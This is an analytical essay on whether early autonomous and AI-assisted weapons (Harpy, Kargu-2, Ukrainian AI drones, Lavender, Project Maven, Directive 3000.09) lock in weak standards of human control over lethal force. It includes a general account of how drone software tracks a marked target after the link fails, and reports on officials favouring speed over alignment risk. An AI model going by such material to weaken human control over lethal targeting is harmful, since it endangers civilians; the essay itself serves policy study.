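In the best-known dispute about the Harpy, in 2004 and 2005, the United States pressed Israel not to upgrade the ones it had sold to China, because China might use them against Taiwan. The dispute was not about the Harpy's autonomy, but hardly anyone was debating autonomous weapons at the time, so the lack of complaint does not show that governments had accepted that autonomy.

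The Harpy attacks without an operator's approval, but most later loitering munitions apparently do not, which suggests that the Harpy did not set the pattern. Bode and Watts examined 24 models, which at least 16 states had acquired. Most makers advertised that an operator approves each attack, and most of the models reportedly let the operator call one off. The Harpy's own successor, the Harop, has a camera and a link to an operator. The likely reason is that later munitions can attack a wider range of targets than radars. Almost any radar of the right type belongs to an air defence unit, but a road may carry civilian trucks as well as military ones.

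The range of targets has widened to include people. Fourteen of the 24 models can carry a fragmentation warhead to use against them, and the Israeli company UVision advertises one of its munitions for targets in "populated urban areas". At least eight models appear to have software that recognises targets or objects, though Bode and Watts could not verify this from open sources.

Bode and Watts argue that these weapons have set precedents for accepting less human control. They also urge states to "affirm, retain, and strengthen the current standard" of direct human assessment, which implies that a fairly demanding standard already exists. Both could be true if operators still approve every attack but know less about what they are approving. To show that, researchers would need to know how well operators can see the target and how often they refuse an attack. Bode and Watts acknowledge that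 public sources limit what can be learned about this.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of an autonomous attack comes from a United Nations (2021) report to the Security Council by a panel of experts investigating who had broken the arms embargo on Libya. On 27 March 2020, Libya's internationally recognised government announced a Turkish-backed offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that during it, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

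The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour. The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but did not state which mode a Kargu-2 was in during any particular attack or whether one had killed anybody. When journalists noticed the passage in May 2021, many went further and presented it as the first time a machine had attacked soldiers on its own.

The claim of an autonomous attack is weak evidence, partly because readers cannot tell which source supported the sentence about programming. For this part of the report, the panel listed confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses, its own analysis and social media commentary. Turkey had not given it detailed answers about arms shipments. The panel itself, however, had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

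The behaviour of STM, the manufacturer, is much better documented. In a 2018 video it advertised the Kargu-2's ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget" once the operator had entered the target's coordinates, and it promoted the weapon as having autonomous and manual modes. After the UN report, STM said the weapon was autonomous only in navigation. Its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and Watts compared the statements and concluded that STM had most likely changed how it described the weapon rather than the weapon itself.

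This retreat is good evidence that the norm of human control had some force in 2021. STM gave up a selling point and stressed the operator's role, so it evidently expected somebody important to disapprove of a weapon without human control. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of self-justification as evidence of a norm. But the criticism is known to have restricted only STM's advertising. The company announced an export sale of the Kargu in July 2021, about two months after the headlines.

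### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

Drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an article published by the US Army War College (Kirichenko 2025). Many are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Their weakness is the radio link. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, found the standard models very easy to jam. The link also tends to fail just before the strike, when the drone drops low behind trees or buildings and nears the jammers that protect its target.

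Engineers responded with software that can complete the attack. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it in each new video frame and steers the drone to keep it centred. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards the target. The simplest version follows a pattern of pixels and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. More advanced versions use neural networks trained on images of military targets, so they can suggest a target to the pilot or find one again after losing sight of it.

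A drone that only follows what its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selected the target. But the pilot can no longer change the decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and if a child runs into the road in that time, nobody can stop the attack. Gunners have always faced the same limit, since they cannot recall a shell. The practice therefore meets the standard armies accept for artillery but falls short of the one makers advertise for most loitering munitions.

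Both armies took up this guidance quickly. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By January 2026 both were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarised New York Times reporting. In July Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones pounding Russian supply lines. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in late October that both countries were using AI-powered drones.

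These accounts agree closely enough that the trend is well established. Its size is harder to judge because "AI drone" can mean a drone with simple tracking software or one that selects its own targets. Kirichenko reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by video-guided drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Manufacturers and drone units have reason to present such figures favourably, but half that improvement would still explain the rapid adoption, even if precedent played no part.

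Some Russian drones may choose their own targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That October, near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, which Frontliner describes as identifying and selecting targets by itself. If that is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. Captured parts can prove that a drone carried a camera and a fast processor, but they are weaker evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target on a given flight.

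Fibre-optic drones were another answer to jamming, alongside software. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Such a drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, so it has no radio signal to jam and the pilot can steer it until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

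The cable's success weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to let software control the last seconds of an attack. The National Guard heavily used a method that keeps the pilot in control, presumably because it worked and not because the Guard valued human judgement. The switch also shows that a force at war can quickly replace most of its drones, so lock-in through equipment seems less likely for cheap weapons than for ships or missile batteries.

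### Which decisions people still make

Pilots in Ukraine still choose most targets. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering weekly, reported in June that pilots flew the drones by hand while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final stretch. A caption in the article suggested that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, wrote that the systems he had examined in March needed a person to choose the target but could then complete the strike under jamming.

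Ukraine's official policy is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported in August 2026 that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the rules are internal instructions, but then outsiders cannot easily check how widely they apply. UNITED24 is backed by the Ukrainian state, so its account is decent evidence of the position Ukraine wants to present but weaker evidence of what units do.

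Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to faster software. His objection is persuasive when software proposes a target and a person has seconds to agree, but less so when a pilot finds the target before the software takes over.

Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses against incoming attack drones, fit his description better. UNITED24 credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. One Ukrainian drone maker is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people "only at the last step", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Like naval guns such as the Phalanx, interceptors attack machines and have little time to do it. If Ukraine does remove the last human step, it will find that easier to justify for interceptors than for drones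 that hunt soldiers.

According to Kakissis, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI might lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. His prediction implies that people still led those decisions in October 2026.

### A claim of fully autonomous killing

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the maker of that interceptor battery, also made the most serious claim from this war. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), he described a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searching a defined area and attacking whatever they found. They sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

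If this happened as he described it, the drones were autonomous weapons that attacked people, and no one could intervene. UNITED24 noted that his statements were the only evidence. His account is more credible because he knows the technology, gave his name and described a modest result, but it is still weak evidence because he sells drones and stands to gain from publicity. His colleagues inspected the scene afterwards, but they could not tell from it whether the software had distinguished soldiers from other people.

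The claim is not evidence that the practice spread. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The ministry's rules now forbid such an attack, but it is unclear whether the trial or any criticism of it led to the rules.

Kokhanovskyy told a magazine that "everything it sees will be killed", whereas five years earlier the Turkish company STM denied that its drone could attack without an operator. This may mean that manufacturers now have less to lose by making such a claim. But STM was selling to foreign governments in peacetime and Kokhanovskyy's country was fighting off an invasion, so the two cases are too different to prove a trend.

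Defenders of Ukraine's use of AI usually argue that the country needs it to survive. Hoskins himself said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Anyone who argues this way is claiming an exception, and so accepts that a rule applies to everyone else. The argument would become a precedent for ordinary use if states in less danger began to make it too.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

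In April 2024 +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli targeting aid of the same name. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had relied on the program almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. At its peak it marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that commanders decided how high a score made someone a target. Users of the American SKYNET program also had to decide where to set a threshold. The officers said that a check of a sample had found about one name in ten to be wrong. The army still let them adopt the lists without examining the program's reasons or the underlying intelligence. Some spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the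 target was a man, and one described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, so such a check would require little human work. Nobody has shown that officers reviewed the whole list this way.

Many outlets, including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), repeated the claims, but this added no evidence. The Conversation pointed out that even the Guardian's separate report used the same six people. The six insiders' compatible accounts are moderate evidence of what happened in their units during those weeks, but weaker evidence about the whole army or the rest of the war.

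The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

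The IDF (2024) described the procedure in a longer account that June. An analyst examines the intelligence, a second authorised officer approves the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike after considering the expected harm to civilians. Another program, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. The rules forbid using either program as the only basis for a target.

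The two accounts differ partly because the IDF describe what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. An examination can be independent, as the rules demand, and still last 20 seconds, and the IDF do not say how long one took. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant, and outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the program. Both agree that it existed and organised information about suspected militants, so the evidence for that is strong. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

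The deaths that the officers described resulted from human decisions as well as software. The officers said that commanders had permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Strikes under that limit would have killed many civilians even if every name on the list had been correct.

Israeli officials defended the tools as normal. A spokesman said the database was "similar to those used in other militaries", Space War reported, and the IDF's page, updated in October 2026, still describes this kind of data processing as something militaries do worldwide. But the officials were defending a database whose results an analyst checks independently. They denied approving names in 20 seconds rather than defending the practice, which affirmed the standard their critics accused them of breaking. Another army could cite the official account as a precedent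 for using such programs, but not for treating a brief check as enough.

Criticism may have limited one practice. The officers told +972 that the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to strike in their homes, partly because of American pressure. They also said the method no longer worked well because so many homes had been destroyed and so many people displaced. The IDF has not given up the tools and says it intends to continue using modern technology.

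Before the war, an officer who later commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, argued in a book for a machine that would relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to +972 Magazine. The IDF says it first used Habsora in operations in 2021. At least some senior officers therefore saw faster target production as an improvement before October 2023, which fits Bode and Huelss's account of efficiency as a procedural norm.

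### Targeting aids in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

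Cooper was in a position to know and volunteered the information, so his statement is strong evidence that American forces used AI, though it reveals much less about the quality of the human decisions. American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Project Maven's software had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance with help from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. These reports are moderate evidence that the software did more than organize data. They did not establish how many of its suggestions officers rejected or how long officers spent on each.

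One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. Preliminary American findings, which newspapers reported in March, pointed to outdated information about a neighbouring military base. Some commentators had quickly blamed AI, but the findings did not show that software had chosen the school. A program that ranks targets quickly could still make such an error harder to catch by leaving people less time to notice that a record is old, and that possibility is a reason to investigate.

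The war also showed, on a small scale, how the military can come to depend on software. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, and newspapers reported that the military used Claude in the strikes that began the next day. This meets part of the test for lock-in, because someone with authority wanted a change and the difficulty of replacing the software delayed it. But the military kept using a supplier's product, not a standard of human control, and the deadline implied that the product could be replaced within six months.

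American and Israeli officials publicly defended targeting aids in much the same way, saying that the software assists a person who makes the decision. This similarity is to be expected from Bode's argument about a reduced human role, but it does not show that one government copied the other. Lawyers for both governments work under the same body of law, and the United States had adopted its language about human judgement in 2012, long before the public heard of Lavender.

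### Why common use does not yet bind later systems

A practice becomes ordinary when many units use it and officials no longer treat it as exceptional. War reporting can show this fairly well, even without secret documents. Guidance that survives jamming went from limited to wide use on both sides in about a year, and commanders in two wars have acknowledged using software to help them handle targets.

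To show that the practice binds armies, researchers would need to see them keep it after the reasons for it had gone. So far those reasons remain. Russia and Ukraine still jam each other's drones, and commanders still want more targets than analysts can produce by hand. An army that keeps the practice now may simply be responding to those conditions.

The war could also affect equipment and rules differently. Analysts and NATO military officials interviewed for *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) say Ukraine has changed the direction of military technology. Other armies may well buy similar drones as a result, yet still require the operator to be able to abort an attack. Showing that the war influenced the rules would take more specific evidence, such as a training manual that copies a Ukrainian procedure.

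Data could make some of these systems hard to abandon. Kirichenko notes that the war is producing extensive battlefield data for training AI. If each flight improves the software, the most widely used system gains an advantage that newcomers cannot easily match, much as in Arthur's model. This advantage would favour particular software and its owners. It would lock in a low standard of human control only if adding more control meant giving up the software. There is little reason to think it would, since a pilot with a working link can supervise the same program.

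Public evidence is also a poor sample of what armies do. Drone units publish videos of hits more readily than videos of attacks they called off, which makes the weapons look more effective than they are. Journalists hear about targeting programs mostly when somebody is worried enough to leak, which makes the human checks look worse than they are. Diplomats are nonetheless growing more concerned about these weapons, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, mentioned their use in Sudan as well as in Ukraine and Gaza.

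Ukraine may provide a better test once the fighting stops. Suppose its defence ministry then requires that operators be able to abort every attack, including in the last seconds. If units comply within a year or two by using cables or better radios, the wartime practice of letting software finish attacks was common but not locked in. If the change fails because the ministry's drones, training courses and suppliers all depend on that practice, it has locked in. If the ministry instead lets a later drone choose its own targets, and justifies this by citing years of attacks completed by software, that would be evidence that the wartime practice influenced later policy.

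## The record in military doctrine and procurement

Armies seldom publish their wartime practices, but some publish their rules, so readers can compare one version with the next. The United States has the most useful record because its defence department issued two full versions of the same policy on autonomous weapons ten years apart.

### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no weapons. Some need only the usual purchasing approval, and others also need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and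 again before fielding.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. They include missiles that lock on after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Weapons that select targets by themselves are also exempt if they defend a crewed ship or staffed base against very fast or massed attacks, an operator can stop them, and they do not select people as targets. Non-lethal weapons such as jammers aimed at equipment are exempt too. All of these weapons still need testing and a legal review.

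A ship's Phalanx gun is therefore exempt from the senior review. A drone is also exempt if its pilot marks a tank and its software steers the last few seconds, because the directive lists "terminal guidance" towards selected targets as semi-autonomous. A drone sent to find and attack any tank in a valley would need the review. American policy already treated terminal guidance more leniently a decade before jamming made it common in Ukraine.

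The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced this text in January 2023 and kept most of it.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words |
| Homing munitions aimed at targets an operator chose | Exempt from senior review | Exempt from senior review |
| Supervised defensive weapons | Exempt when defending crewed platforms or staffed installations | Also exempt when firing from another location, or when defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
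| Groups of targets an operator may select | No definition | One particular formation of tanks, for example, but not a model of tank |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Modified weapons | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially |

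Some of these changes make the policy stricter. Under the 2012 text, a manufacturer could have argued that an operator who chose "enemy tanks of this model" had selected a target group. The 2023 definition rules out that argument. The loss of the rule on communications matters less than it seems to, because a weapon that picks new targets when its link fails is autonomous by definition and so needs the senior review unless another exemption covers it.

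Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the "basic structure and substance" of the old one, including waivers and ambiguous terms. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, was more sympathetic but also found that the update clarified the policy without substantially changing it. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense thought the update had turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could actually follow, and one suspected that it was meant to encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead. Critics and sympathisers agree that little changed, so the persistence of the early text is well established.

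It is not evidence of lock-in, though, because nobody in charge of the policy seems to have wanted a different standard. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, since the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. That flexibility lets the phrase cover any weapon, so there is little need to replace it.

The standard's flexibility also makes it hard to know what it has required in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon would not comment on their reviews. Outsiders can read the questions senior officials must ask about a new weapon, but they cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected one because of the answers.

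### Whether existing weapons shaped the exemptions

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote in his book *Army of None* that the uses it exempted were already common and that developers who kept to existing practice were free to proceed. His account is unusually direct evidence of influence because he helped draft the directive.

The 2012 exemption covered the automatic defence of a staffed radar station but not an unstaffed one, although both can face the same missile with the same few seconds to respond. The speed of attacks therefore does not explain where the drafters drew the line. Some attacks are too fast for people to deal with one at a time, but that would justify automatic defences at both stations, whether or not such defences already existed. Perhaps the drafters thought that only the defence of human lives justified an automatic weapon, or they may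 simply have been describing the defences that the navy and army owned.

The 2023 revision weakens the first of these readings. By then the US Navy was testing uncrewed ships and operating small drone boats in the Gulf, and the department extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, but not to weapons that defend unstaffed installations. A rule meant to save lives would exempt neither kind of weapon, and a rule based on speed would exempt both, so the distinction makes more sense if officials were following what the services were buying.

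The extension is also looser than the original. The exemption for crewed ships covers only "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The new clause on uncrewed vessels has neither limit, though it still requires a supervising operator and allows only equipment as a target. On its face, it would cover a weapon that fires on an approaching boat even when the operator has several minutes to decide.

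Officials took an exemption that suited weapons like the Phalanx, kept its basic form, and applied it to a new purpose with fewer conditions. This is the best documentary evidence in the American record that permission for an early system can spread to later ones. But officials did this by changing the text, which shows that the old wording did not bind them.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. The deadline was 3 September, but as far as is publicly known, the department had not issued a new text by early December, so the 2023 version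 is the latest available.

The order for yearly reviews may matter as much as the rewrite. The 2012 directive was due to expire after ten years unless officials renewed it, so its drafters had already guarded against rules lasting through neglect. Under a yearly review, officials would have to decide every year whether to keep each provision. Provisions would be less likely to survive by accident, but each new leadership would also have an early chance to remove a safeguard.

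The directive has gained defenders outside the Pentagon. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. He warned that an accident caused by a hastily fielded weapon could cost the United States its access to foreign bases, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an accident. Human Rights Watch had criticised the directive as too weak in 2023, but by 2026 Gallego was defending it as the baseline. An early rule can gain influence over later ones in this way.

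Some in Congress want to make parts of the directive harder to change by putting them in a statute, which a defence secretary could not replace without Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on provisions in the 2027 defence bill, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also argues for putting safeguards in the act. If these provisions become law, they will be a deliberate attempt to lock in a norm.

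Analysts disagree about which part of the directive most needs changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a separate targeting aid escapes the senior review however much it influences who is killed. This exclusion was easier to defend in 2012, when software played a smaller part in choosing targets, and it now has the most doubtful consequences of the directive's early choices.

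### British, Chinese and Russian policy

*The Cove*, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several allied standards and lists the British one as "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. The ministry's wider policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase but qualified it with a term nearly as flexible as the American one. It had already abandoned its 2017 definition, which no existing weapon met.

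The source of NATO's wording is clearer. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles for military AI under which its staff would exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's principles of October 2021 contain the same phrase. This is good evidence of influence, particularly as the United States is NATO's largest member. But the phrase is loose enough for every ally to accept, so sharing it does not show that the allies also agreed on, for example, how long an officer should spend checking a target.

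China supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them very narrowly. In papers for the UN talks, it listed defining features such as the absence of human intervention throughout the attack and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. That definition would exclude any weapon with an off switch and practically every weapon that armed forces now own. China has also made "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on AI, a central aim of its military modernisation. Its published position gives little indication of what level of human control its own officers regard as normal.

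Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022. Russia accepts that people should keep control of such weapons but holds that each state may choose the form of control and that existing law is enough. This position, like the American and British ones, allows weapons already in service.

The four governments have different alliances and political systems, but none has adopted a standard that would force it to retire a major existing system. This could be because current arsenals shape policy or because governments simply dislike giving up useful weapons, and the documents alone are not enough to tell which.

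### From trial to programme: Project Maven

Procurement can preserve a practice without anyone writing it into policy. A new military technology usually starts as a trial, with research money and a small team. If a unit in the field likes it, officials write a formal requirement, set up an office to manage it and budget for it several years ahead. In the United States, it is then called a "program of record". Multi-year contracts, training courses and sales to allies often follow, and each gives more people a reason to keep the system.

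Project Maven went through all of these stages. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, created a small team to apply machine learning to drone video. Drones in the campaign against Islamic State were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and the team's first task was to train software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. American forces were using the first version by December. Google supplied some of the technology, but thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew its contract when the contract expired in March 2019. Other companies took over the work.

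The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then became an enthusiastic user of the software, testing it in repeated live-fire exercises from 2020 and sending complaints back to the engineers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later reported that the corps hoped about 20 people could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

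Parts of Maven became a program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in late 2023. In May 2024 the software company Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which puts sensor data, maps and possible targets on one screen. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion, and by then the system had more than 20,000 users. NATO bought a version in 2025. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make the Palantir system a program of record across the armed forces by the end of September.

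Over those nine years, Maven went from labelling objects in video to reportedly suggesting and ranking targets by the time of the Iran war. It remained a targeting aid throughout, so none of these changes had to trigger the senior review for autonomous weapons. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Maven is good evidence that an early classification can stay in place after the facts that made it reasonable have changed, though one would need the Pentagon's internal reviews to know whether officials examined the change in some other way.

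### What raises the cost of changing course

Suppose a defence ministry requires officers to see the original image, and the date it was taken, before they approve a target. This modest improvement would help where the intelligence on a building is years out of date. But the screen may show only a ranked list, so the ministry would need new software. Some of the databases feeding the list may record dates inconsistently or not at all. The supplier may own the code and charge for each change. Training courses teach the old screen, and an ally that shares target data may have built its own system around the existing format.

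Training alone can take a lot of time. One extra 40-hour week for each of 20,000 users adds up to 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. The total rises with the number of users, which is the condition for lock-in in Arthur's model.

Staffing may matter more than software. If a headquarters actually cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20, it could not easily return to slower checking, because the people who would do it would have moved to other jobs or left the forces. To review each target for longer, it would have to accept far fewer targets or spend a long time recruiting. No American headquarters is known to have made such deep cuts, but they are the most plausible way for procurement to lock in a low level of human judgement as well as a brand of software.

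The F-35 fighter is a well-documented case of lock-in by contract. The Pentagon did not secure the rights to much of the aircraft's technical data in the original agreements, so it depends on the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for much of the maintenance. In 2023 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, called that approach "acquisition malpractice" and promised not to repeat it on the next fighter. Kendall had authority and wanted a different arrangement, but the Pentagon lacked the data rights it needed. However, the case shows only that dependence on a supplier persisted, and it does not concern who decides to fire.

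Buyers can reduce these costs if they act early. Since 2019 American law has generally required major new weapons programmes to use modular designs, whose interfaces let one company's component replace another's. A contract can also give the government ownership of its data, access for independent testers and records of how long officers spent on each approval. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took up responsible procurement of military AI in 2026. The purchasing stage deserves this attention because a ministry can ask for a better review screen as a condition of sale before it signs, but afterwards has to buy one from a company that knows the ministry cannot easily switch suppliers.

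### The 2026 strategy and its preference for speed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". It set up seven leading projects, including one on AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. It also called for military users to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

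Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what its users intend. There is a reasonable argument for this view. An opponent with faster targeting could destroy American forces while they were still testing their software, and slow approval can leave soldiers with worse equipment than they could have had. But 30 days leaves little time to find out how a new model fails under unfamiliar conditions. Haste also makes units more likely to settle into routines before anyone has considered whether those routines are good.

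In principle, swapping models so often should weaken lock-in to any one of them, but it may strengthen lock-in to the way humans control them. If the model changes several times a year while the screen and the approval procedure stay the same, officers will carry their habits from one model to the next, even if the new model makes different mistakes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the strategy, officials also had to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This requirement conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified American networks.

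Anthropic wanted to keep two exclusions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He said they might prove important for defence later and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The company said that, as far as it knew, the exclusions had never affected a government mission.

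Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude in either way, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. On this view, elected governments make those decisions and answer for them, and a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will object. The law and the department's own directive, in this view, already set the limits.

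When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Arms Control Today called the government's actions against the company "unprecedented". Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a parallel designation in force while the case continued. Neither interim ruling settled whether a supplier may refuse a lawful military use. It is unclear how far the armed forces have replaced Claude since.

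The government's position has become general policy. NSPM-11 instructs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with it, according to Small Wars Journal, though officials may grant waivers of up to a year. The waivers imply that agencies depend on some suppliers, since they would serve little purpose if every supplier were easy to replace. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also restricts suppliers' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system.

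The Pentagon and Anthropic fought hard over uses that the Pentagon said it did not intend and Anthropic said had never come up. Informed people on both sides evidently expected the first contracts for this technology to influence later ones, though their expectation does not prove that early terms bind.

The reach of a contractual ban also depended on how it defined the weapons. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous" weapons, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes a supervised Phalanx. A ban on "autonomous weapons" in the directive's sense would therefore have covered ordinary ship defence, while a ban only on weapons operating without any human involvement might have allowed a great deal, depending on how much involvement was enough to exempt a weapon.

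### How quickly leaders can change the rules

The strongest evidence against lock-in is how much Hegseth changed in one year. Besides signing the AI strategy, he created a single manager for uncrewed systems, a change reported in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). At the end of September he announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, which Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*) described as a response to a purchasing system slower than the technology. By early December the command's leaders were setting near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November memo aimed to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

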